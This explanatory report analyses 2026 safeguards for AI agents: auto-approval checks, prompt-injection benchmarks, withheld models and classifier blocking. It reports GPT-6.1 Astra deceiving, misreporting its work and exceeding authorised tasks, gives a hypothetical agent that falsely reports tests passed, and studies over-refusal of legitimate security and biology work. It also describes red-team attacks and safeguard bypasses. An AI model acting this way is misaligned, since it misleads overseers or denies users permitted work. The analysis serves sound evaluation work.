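These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often its systems flagged each kind. Suppose that out of 10,000 sessions of each kind, the systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 in auto mode. About six manual sessions and about seven auto mode sessions would then contain serious unrequested harm, so auto mode would have a slightly higher rate of harm despite its lower percentage. If the systems instead flagged 100 of each, auto mode would have fewer than half as many harmful sessions.

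The two groups of users may also differ, because auto mode wasn't yet the default and people had to choose it. People may have kept manual approval because they were working on live systems, where mistakes do more damage. The result fits Anthropic's claim that auto mode is safer than ordinary approval, but it can't show that the mode caused the difference.

Customer reports are even weaker evidence. About 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block, which Anthropic calls evidence that the check is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 reviewed actions would have about a 10% chance of a block even if every action were harmless. To support its claim, Anthropic would need to say how many of the blocks were correct.

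### Codex's auto-review

OpenAI released a similar check for Codex in April 2026. It has the same name as the check in dots, auto-review, but it reviews only requests to leave the sandbox. The agent works freely inside the sandbox, and a separate AI agent, instead of the user, decides whether to approve each request to leave it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 10,000 agent actions from OpenAI's own use. The agent took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have meant 720 interruptions. OpenAI estimates that auto-review reduces interruptions roughly 200-fold overall.

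In this example, the sandbox lets 93% of actions proceed without any review. OpenAI advises companies to fix the sandbox first if too many routine actions need approval. For instance, a team that often works in two project folders could add the second folder to the sandbox instead of having auto-review approve access each time.

Auto-review doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, so if the agent deletes the wrong file in the user's project, no request reaches the reviewer. Claude Code's check covers many commands that affect only the project, so it can catch some of these mistakes, but it also has more chances to block something harmless.

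The two companies also give their checks different information. Claude Code's check doesn't receive the agent's explanations or most of the material the agent has read. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer in Codex receives the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions, and can look up missing facts. The Codex reviewer might therefore recognise that a file being deleted is a disposable copy, when the information given to Claude Code's check would show only a deletion, but it also has to read text that could come from an attacker.

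In OpenAI's tests, auto-review denied 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections in the most serious categories. The rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2% when OpenAI also counted destructive deletions and data tampering, though OpenAI says most of the extra misses weren't serious enough to block. Anthropic's 83% detection rate for overeager actions comes from real cases, so the two companies' results don't show which check is better.

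Auto-review also approved 99.1% of the requests in a sample that OpenAI's users had approved. This shows that it rarely gets in users' way, but it is poor evidence of good judgement, since people approve dangerous requests too. Trębacz and colleagues add that testers could mislead Auto-review in some cases, and warn against treating it as a guarantee of security.

### Tests by outside groups

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode for Anthropic in a two-week pilot. It placed artificial attacks in recordings of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the results to improve the check. On attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were designed to find failures,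 so the rate in ordinary use will differ.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) identifies choices that a better model won't settle, including when a check should step in. A check that acts as soon as the agent writes risky code may block work that would never have done harm, but one that waits until the agent runs or publishes the code has fewer chances to prevent harm. Apollo also notes that a check with more information can judge better, but it costs more, takes longer and is more exposed to prompt injection.

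Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections in Claude Code and Codex in July 2026. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each on every model.

| | Without the automated check | With the automated check |
|---|---|---|
| **Recent Claude models in Claude Code** | 0.09% of attacks succeeded | None |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex** | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Auto-review stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Codex. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode, so the test is good evidence of the models' resistance but provides little evidence of how much auto mode adds. Anthropic paid for the comparison, which left out both companies' browser safeguards, and OpenAI has since updated auto-review.

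This type of safeguard looks worse in tests that Anthropic didn't commission. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode on 682 coding tasks in which an ordinary request could easily lead to harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode, compared with 19.7% when the agent acted without approval. The share of tasks completed safely was also lower with auto mode, at 44% compared with 57.4%.

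Neither the agent nor the model doing the checking was Anthropic's, and the runs without approval used different software around the agent. Claude Code customers therefore can't use the result to predict how often the product will fail. But it suggests that how well the design works depends heavily on the models, and that a check can greatly reduce the amount of work completed when tasks are full of hazards.

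Zhu and colleagues found a larger benefit when they had an AI model answer the permission requests of six coding products. Attacks succeeded 29.2% of the time with this reviewer and 95.6% when the agents acted without review. But the agents met 77.1% of legitimate requirements with the reviewer, down from 95.4% without it. The drop varied widely between products, and in Claude Code the agent did slightly better with the reviewer, possibly because some attacks also damaged the work. These figures come from only two tasks, both designed to make harmful steps look necessary, so the drop is probably smaller in everyday use.

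### Checking what a command does

A command can look harmless and still do damage, because its effect depends on the files it uses. Wu and colleagues give the example of `make clean && make`, which programmers use to delete temporary files and rebuild a program. A project's own instructions for "clean" can also delete the source code, and a check that examines only the command can't detect this.

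A system called Caper combines a sandbox with an automated check. It saves a copy of the environment, runs the command in the sandbox and records which files changed, which sensitive files the command read and which connections it attempted. An AI model then compares this record with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and sends the agent the reason.

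Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. When the model judged only the conversation, it blocked 61.8% of the twins, and harm still occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks. When it had the record of effects, it blocked 1% of the twins, and harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks.

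Caper added little delay or expense. Running the command in the sandbox added about half a second when Caper approved it and 1.5 seconds when it didn't, and the cost of the AI models rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents a task. When Caper replaced auto mode's own check in Claude Code, the harm rate on the 682 coding tasks fell from 14.8% to 10%. Caper's designers ran these tests themselves and didn't include attackers who knew how the system worked.

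Caper can only undo what stays in the sandbox, so Wu and colleagues switched off the network. This works for rebuilding a program or reorganising files, but it wouldn't work for an agent that sends emails or pays bills, because nobody can try out a payment and then undo it.

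## Why are some capabilities withheld or limited to approved users?

Developers withhold a capability when approval prompts and sandboxes can't make it safe, usually because some users might misuse it or the agent might misreport what it did. These safeguards don't stop a criminal who approves every step and grants whatever access the agent needs. Even an honest user can't supervise an agent that acts without asking and then misdescribes its work. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because it feared misuse, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that September because of the model's misleading reports.

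### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model whose skill with code also made it exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. When Anthropic announced it on April 7, the company said the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in critical infrastructure. That information could help the makers repair their systems or help criminals break into them.

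Anthropic gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. In early June it expanded the programme from about 50 organisations to roughly 200. The company explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a general release would need very strong safeguards against misuse, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built yet.

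On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. It said it had been improving its safeguards for months and that they were now robust enough. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before launch. That work may well justify the release, but the release is somewhat at odds with the company's statement a few days earlier that nobody had the necessary safeguards.

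The main change was a new set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers for signs of misuse. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for weaknesses, and they found no universal way around the classifiers in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks ruling out such a bypass is probably impossible, so it aims to make one slow and expensive enough that the company can intervene before anyone uses it widely.

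### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026 but withheld it because of safety concerns. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes used external tools or services even when that could be unsafe.

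The same model had become better at finishing difficult work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. An agent that stops at every error message will rarely exceed its instructions, but it will leave many jobs unfinished.

Restricting the model to approved customers wouldn't have stopped it from misreporting its work. Suppose a bank asks an agent to update its payment software and test the result, and the agent skips a failing test but reports that everything passed. Even a trustworthy bank will then approve the update based on false information. A sandbox could block the agent's access to outside services, but it wouldn't prevent the false report.

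OpenAI will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, investigate what went wrong and use further training to reward the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. In the meantime, it launched dots on the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", but outsiders can learn little from that about how far short it fell or how much a successor would have to improve.

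### One model under two sets of safeguards

A developer worried about misuse can offer the same model with different safeguards to different people. Anthropic has done this since June, currently with Claude Fable 5.2 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 for approved organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that both are the same underlying model, and they cost the same.

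Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, explains how the public version handles cybersecurity. A detector reads the model's internal activity during every exchange and flags anything that appears related to the subject. A second AI model examines the flagged exchanges and decides whether to block them, taking the detector's verdict into account. If an exchange is blocked, on most interfaces an older and less capable Claude model answers instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback and tells the user when it happens.

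A security team that needs more access can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, and a biology laboratory can apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the cybersecurity programme has had three levels of access since October, so a team can request the one that suits its work. In its first plan for biologists' access, Anthropic intended to lift the biology safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

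| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can use it** | The public | Approved organisations |
| **Ordinary coding and office work** | Allowed | Allowed |
| **Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system)** | Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead | Allowed with approval for cybersecurity |
| **Most biology research** | Claude Opus 5 answers instead | Allowed with approval for life sciences |

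Most people will notice little difference between Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific work by agents, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Security specialists lose far more, because the classifiers fired so consistently in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like the older Opus 4.8.

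OpenAI also restricts advanced cybersecurity work more tightly than general use. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was its first model to reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI limited advanced security work with the model to a group of testers and planned to extend access to defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Ordinary subscribers could still use the model for other tasks once it reached their plans.

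### Releasing to a small group first

A staged release limits who gets a product at first, so the developer can fix problems before they affect everyone. Anthropic opened Claude Duet to a waitlist in the US. OpenAI gave dots to Pro and business subscribers before Plus subscribers. GPT-6 Astra went first to customers in OpenAI's Daybreak programme and a select group of others, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

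A small group of users will quickly find common problems but may miss rare ones. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 sessions. If 1,000 people from a waitlist each use it five times, there is only about a 39% chance that any of them will see the mistake. If the developer then admits 100,000 people who use it at the same rate, it should expect about 50 cases. A developer therefore learns more by expanding in several steps, with time to investigate between them, than by going straight from a small trial to a full release.

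The first users may also be unrepresentative, since people who pay for an expensive plan or join a waitlist probably know more about AI than later customers do and may be better at spotting a badly worded permission. Still, a waitlist might have exposed Muse's confusing "allow always" option before the agent reached millions of people.

Companies also stage releases for reasons unrelated to safety. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks at first, because it expected high demand and wasn't sure it had enough computing capacity. Offering a popular agent first to subscribers on the most expensive plans also gives people a reason to upgrade.

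### Harmless work that gets blocked

Anthropic blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless, a practice it calls a "safety margin". A wider margin catches more disguised attacks but also blocks more honest users whose work resembles an attack. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the cybersecurity margin much wider than in any previous launch.

Anthropic went further in biology and blocked almost everything. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that useful and dangerous work can involve the same steps. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic could have held the model back until it had a more precise classifier, but estimated that this would delay everyone's access by weeks or months.

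The company has since narrowed the blocks, with one step in the other direction.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect reported |
|---|---|---|
| **June** | Fable 5 launches with broad classifiers | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions |
| **July** | Stricter cybersecurity classifier | More harmless coding requests flagged |
| **August** | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
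| **September** | Fable 5.1, with a revised cybersecurity classifier | 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity |
| **November** | Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

The September figure comes from ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*. In that update, Anthropic also began letting everyone use Fable to look for vulnerabilities in source code. But it kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks, and it acknowledged that Fable 5.1 was still more likely to block requests than Opus 5. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the November figures come from early testing and that Anthropic says the safeguards remained as robust as before.

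If 100 harmless cybersecurity requests triggered the original classifier, the September update would have reduced that to 40. If the November improvement applied equally to harmless requests, about 16 would still trigger it. This is a large improvement, but the false positive rate can't be calculated from these figures, because the original 100 blocks could have come from 200 harmless requests or 200,000.

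The figure of under 5% is the share of all sessions that involved a fallback, whether or not the request was harmless. It isn't a false positive rate either, although critics and supporters have sometimes treated it as one. Most sessions had nothing to do with security or biology. If 4% of all sessions involved security work and the classifier interrupted every one of them, the figure would still be below 5%.

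A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US said that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards significantly more often than the 5% figure suggested, and that standard terms such as "CVE", the label for a publicly listed vulnerability, often triggered them. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found in initial testing that Fable 5 passed his routine incident investigations to the weaker model, according to a CSO article reposted by longform.social. Both accounts date from the first version, before the later improvements.

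Anthropic said that even after the August update, Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The update made it much easier to ask about laboratory results or symptoms, but questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to the weaker model.

A hidden limit can waste more of a researcher's time than a refusal, because she may spend days looking for an error in her own work instead of switching to another tool. Anthropic originally had Fable give less effective help with some requests about developing advanced AI models, without notifying the user. Willison reported that, after an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made these limits visible. He welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of restriction.

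### Waiting for approval

Security teams outside Project Glasswing had to wait nearly six months, from April 7 to October 6, before they could apply for a Mythos model through the expanded Cyber Verification Program. During that time, Project Glasswing members could look for flaws in their own systems with a much stronger tool than those teams had.

Access restrictions put small organisations at a particular disadvantage. In August, Anthropic focused its expansion of Mythos access on organisations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements, according to SecurityWeek. Unlike a bank, a volunteer who maintains a free program used by thousands of companies probably can't assign staff to meet those requirements, even though a flaw in the program could expose all those companies.

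Anthropic has tried to reach some of these people without giving them direct access to the model. Companies on its Enterprise plan can use Mythos through Claude Security, a product that scans their code and suggests repairs. This seems a sensible compromise, since a scanning product gives its user far less freedom than the model itself. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic also said it was working with security companies to build the model into their products, and promised $35 million in credits for open-source security. But it began with a few larger grants, so most volunteer projects would have to wait.

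Vetting also depends on knowing who the user is. On June 12, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. The public got Fable back nearly three weeks later, on July 1, with the stricter classifier.

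### Should every defender have the strongest tools?

Supporters of broad access argue that attackers will eventually get similar tools, and that defenders need time to repair their systems first. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks said that a capability held by only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry". He argued that defenders could work as fast as attackers if everyone could use it to examine their own code.

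Mozilla's experience with the Firefox browser supports part of this argument. Brian Grinstead, an engineer there, said that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler flaws to find, and that Mythos 5.2 found them at roughly twice the rate of Mythos 5.1. A project without access would have missed those gains. However, Grinstead works closely with Anthropic and was praising its product at launch.

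Withdrawing a model doesn't undo what people have already done with it. Anthropic switched off both models within days of launch, but if a criminal had already used one to break into a power company, that wouldn't have restored the power or recovered the stolen data. In biology, the harm could be catastrophic, which is why Anthropic accepted so many needless blocks.

Blocking a capability can be worthwhile even if misuse is very unlikely. If a block costs honest users $1 million a month in lost time, it breaks even by reducing the monthly chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.01 percentage points. Nobody knows the real chance that precisely, so a developer can use this reasoning to defend almost any restriction. It therefore matters whether the model would give an attacker a capability they don't already have.

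Attackers could apparently use other models for some blocked tasks. When Anthropic examined the Amazon report, it found that weaker models, including two from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. It still trained a stricter classifier, which flagged harmless coding work more often. The change may have been necessary to satisfy the government, but it probably prevented few attacks that a criminal couldn't have carried out with another model.

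Anthropic's test results suggest that it is better to base restrictions on a model's ability to turn software flaws into attacks than on its ability to find them. In a test on open-source software, the restricted model, Mythos 5.1, made some progress towards finding a flaw in 78.7% of trials, compared with 79.4% for Opus 5. But Mythos 5.1 went on to take control of the program on 17 targets, compared with four for Opus 5.

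These results support the September decision to let everyone search source code for vulnerabilities while still blocking attempts to create attacks. A programmer can often repair her own software without a working attack. The compromise is harder on penetration testers, who are paid to show that a flaw would let someone in and still need approval. The policy may also have to change, because newer restricted models may have an advantage at finding flaws too. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of a set of known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards.

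### The November 2026 release pause

On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of frontier models more advanced than its existing ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay announcing the decision, chief executive Amodei argues that the risk of misuse depends heavily on the safeguards developers put in place. Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. It will last until Anthropic is better at flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

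The announcement came three weeks after Anthropic said Fable 5.2 blocked far fewer requests with no loss of protection. The two statements are compatible because a classifier can become much better at recognising harmless work without catching more attacks, and a detection rate that is acceptable for one model may be too low for a more capable successor.

The pause covers only the general release of new models. The public can still use Fable 5.2, and Anthropic can still offer a new model to vetted organisations first, as it did with Mythos Preview. If it does, the small companies and volunteer projects that waited six months to apply for Mythos could have to wait again, this time with no set end date.

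If Amodei's own estimate of the competition is right, a pause has limited value. Freedom Bunker reports that he wrote that the top US companies usually stay within a few months of one another, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six months to a year. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Holding back a model could therefore give defenders a few months to repair their systems, if enough of them have the tools to find the flaws.

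## How much usefulness do restrictions cost?

Restrictions can leave an agent almost as useful as before or make it nearly useless, depending on how they work and on the task. In tests published in 2026, some safeguards barely changed how many harmless tasks an agent completed, while an agent built on one of the most secure designs completed none of a set of open-ended tasks. Figures from real use are harder to interpret because most come from Anthropic, which sells agents, and they lack a proper comparison group.

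### Four measures of usefulness

A restriction can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, make each task take longer or interrupt the user more often. It can also stop people from attempting a task. These effects don't always increase or decrease together. Suppose a bookkeeper gives an agent 40 invoices to pay. If the agent asks about each one, it will pay all 40 but interrupt her 40 times. If it can pay only invoices under $500, it might pay 36 without interrupting her and leave her the other four. She may well prefer the second agent even though it completes less of the work.

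Tasks that nobody attempts are the hardest to observe because they leave no record. Suppose 300 of an agent's users would like it to move money between their accounts, which its developer doesn't allow. In the first month, 200 of them ask and are refused. By the sixth month, nearly all of them have learned not to ask, and the developer's logs contain only ten refusals. All 300 still make their transfers by hand, but the drop in refusals makes the restriction seem 20 times less of a nuisance. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, also miss this lost usefulness, because researchers choose the tasks and the agent attempts all of them.

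A developer could estimate how much usefulness a restriction removes by lifting it for a random group of users and seeing what they do that others don't. No major developer appears to have published such an experiment.

### What does 25% more code mean?

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it reported that among Team and Enterprise customers, people who used auto mode submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). It didn't explain how it calculated the figure or exactly whom it compared.

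As in Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, people had chosen auto mode themselves, and those who already relied heavily on agents had the most reason to choose it. If future adopters were already submitting ten pull requests a week and everyone else eight, comparing the two groups would show a 25% gap even if auto mode had no effect. Comparing the same people before and after they switched would be better, but some might switch because they were starting a busy project. A large customer could get a much clearer answer by turning auto mode on for randomly chosen teams.

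More pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software, either. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption, so the results are less likely to reflect differences in who chose to adopt the tools.

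The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| **Lines of code** | 17.3 times |
| **Commits (saved sets of changes)** | 2.8 times |
| **Pull requests** | 2.5 times |
| **Projects worked on** | 1.5 times |
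| **Releases** | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and pull requests by 150%, but releases rose by only 30%, a fifth as much as pull requests. If Anthropic's 25% shrank in the same proportion, it would mean about 5% more releases. This is only a rough guide, because the study measures the effect of adopting AI tools, not of removing approval prompts from them. The study also leaves out internal company software, which many Team and Enterprise customers write.

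Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for a reviewer's time. With code and human effort weighted equally for illustration, their type of model gives this output at each stage:

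output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1 and human effort stays at 1, 25% more code raises output by about 10%. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The gain shrinks again at the next stage that depends on people.

By the same reasoning, a safeguard that slows down code writing reduces the amount of finished software by less than the drop in pull requests suggests, as long as people remain the bottleneck. People may not use the finished software, either. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. They can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people hadn't discovered them yet.

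### How much autonomy do users give agents?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyses millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies built on Claude. Approval prompts were still the default in Claude Code.

People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times ran about 20% of their sessions with full auto-approval, so the agent never had to ask permission. Those who had used it for 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. It argues that laws requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making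 agents safer.

Users who disliked the product will have left before reaching 750 sessions, so those who remain may differ from the average beginner, which could explain some of the increase in auto-approval. The interruptions show that experienced users pay some attention, but not whether they would notice a dangerous command. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to give the agent missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

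Claude Code also limited its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and sought approval for an action in only 11%. A question about which approach to take can prevent an hour of wasted work, so counting every interruption as a loss of usefulness would make a careful agent look less useful than it is.

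Anthropic also measured how long the agent worked in each turn before stopping. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell somewhat. The median turn took about 45 seconds and hardly changed.

### Can models handle more autonomy than they get?

Anthropic believes its data show a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. The longest runs grew steadily instead of jumping when a new model came out, which suggests that users were becoming more willing to let existing models work alone. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

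Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The longest runs in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic takes this gap as a sign that users give models too little freedom, though it acknowledges that the figures aren't directly comparable. METR's estimate is the time a person would need, not the time the agent would spend. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so the gap could exist even if users were already using the model's full ability.

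METR's estimate also assumes a 50% success rate, which a user might accept for a disposable experiment but not for a change to her company's payroll. The short median turn doesn't show that users are holding the agent back, since someone who wants one line corrected doesn't need a 40-minute run. The improvement among Anthropic's staff could have come from better models, which would need less help even without more freedom.

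Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with auto mode than under the previous default. The old approval prompts evidently stopped Claude when it could have continued. But removing prompts automatically lengthens the time between interruptions, and the figure doesn't measure how much of the extra work was correct.

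An agent that works nine times longer between interruptions doesn't necessarily produce nine times the output. If an agent used to ask a question every two minutes and now asks every 18, a user who takes ten seconds to answer saves about four and a half minutes an hour. She gains much more if she leaves her desk, because the old agent would have stopped within two minutes.

### Task completion with and without safeguards

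Researchers can measure a safeguard's effect on usefulness more cleanly by giving an agent the same harmless tasks with and without it. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an influential benchmark built for this purpose. It has 97 tasks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking software, and 629 tests of whether a prompt injection can divert the agent.

Some of the defences tested made the agent more useful. GPT-4o completed 69% of the harmless tasks without a defence and 85.5% when the software repeated the user's request after each step, presumably because the reminder kept it focused on the task. A detector that halted the agent whenever it suspected an injection made the agent less useful because it raised so many false alarms. Under attack, the agent completed 21% of the user's tasks with the detector and 50% without a defence.

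Google DeepMind introduced a much stricter design, CaMeL, in 2025. Schneier on Security's *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) called it an important advance because it treats AI models as untrusted parts of a secure system instead of relying on them to police themselves. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) explains that one model writes the whole plan before it sees any outside material. A second model reads the emails and web pages but can't change the plan, so instructions hidden in them can't add a step.

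The agent can't easily add a step either. When the hotel agent found that only one booking was refundable, it changed its plan. Under CaMeL, the planning model would have had to write instructions for that case in advance.

*SecureClaw* (2026) presents a rival to CaMeL and compares the two on AgentDojo. It reports that CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. The comparison used an adapted version of CaMeL, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

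AgentDojo probably overstates how well rigid designs work, because only six of its tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing new information. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces 60 shopping, coding and everyday tasks that all require this. Its tasks also include useful instructions from outsiders, such as a checkout page telling the shopper to log in first, which a crude filter would mistake for an attack. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) instead adapts existing benchmarks, including AppWorld, which simulates a personal assistant's work across several apps. It also tests a newer model, DeepSeek-v4-flash.

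| Defence | Attacks that succeeded on AgentDyn | Harmless tasks completed on AgentDyn | Score on harmless AppWorld tasks | Text processed on AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 37.8% | 53.3% | 82.5% | 1× |
| **Marking outside text as untrusted** | 27.6% | 55.0% | 80.4% | 1.09× |
| **Repeating the user's request** | 31.2% | 63.3% | 73.6% | 1.13× |
| **DRIFT (a plan that can change after a check)** | 0.8% | 30.0% | 70.5% | 1.82× |
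| **CaMeL** | 0% | 0% | 33.7% | 2.31× |

The AgentDyn figures are for GPT-4o. Li and colleagues focused on older models because developers have probably trained newer ones to resist the standard attack used in the test. The apparent benefit of repeating the request is only six tasks out of 60, which could be chance. On AppWorld, the same technique lowered the newer model's score by nine points, so a reminder that helps one model may lower another's score.

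CaMeL stopped every attack in the AgentDyn benchmark, partly because it did no useful work there. DRIFT was nearly as secure, but a GPT-4o agent using it would lose 14 of the 32 tasks it could otherwise complete. Marking outside text did not measurably reduce usefulness, but it gave little protection.

These scores don't include any usefulness lost to approval prompts. Li and colleagues noticed that agents often stopped to ask for confirmation and failed the task because the benchmark had no user to answer, so the researchers instructed the agents to finish without asking. Without that instruction, even a sensible question would have counted as a failure, although a real user might have answered it in seconds.

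In other tests, much of the drop in completed tasks came from safeguards wrongly flagging harmless inputs. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested agents that act in a physical or simulated space, such as household robots. An unguarded agent completed 61.9% of safe tasks. That fell to 59.2% with a safeguard that wrongly flagged 2.7% of harmless inputs, and to 45.2% with one that wrongly flagged 26.8%. The slowest safeguard also made the agent take about 20 times as long.

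A developer can't predict how much usefulness an agent will lose just from knowing that it has a safeguard. *MirrorGuard* (2026) tested an agent that operates a computer through its screen and found that it wrongly refused between 2.6% and 84.6% of harmless tasks, depending on the defence. The problem persists with newer models. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter that looked for injections cut DeepSeek-v4-Pro's completion of harmless tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%.

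Better design can recover some of the lost usefulness. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a check that at first blocked 25 of 76 harmless tasks. This fell to 15 when read-only actions were allowed through and a reasoning model reconsidered the actions that the check had flagged. That is still about one harmless task in five, which few people would accept.

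Restrictions may reduce usefulness less when permissions closely match the job. *SkillGuard* (2026) tests a system that works out in advance what each add-on needs and denies it everything else. Task success fell by 6.5% overall but didn't change in Claude Code or Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent.

### When weak ability looks like caution

An agent that abandons a booking halfway may have hit a restriction or failed to navigate the page. The user sees an unfinished task either way, but loosening the restriction would help only in the first case.

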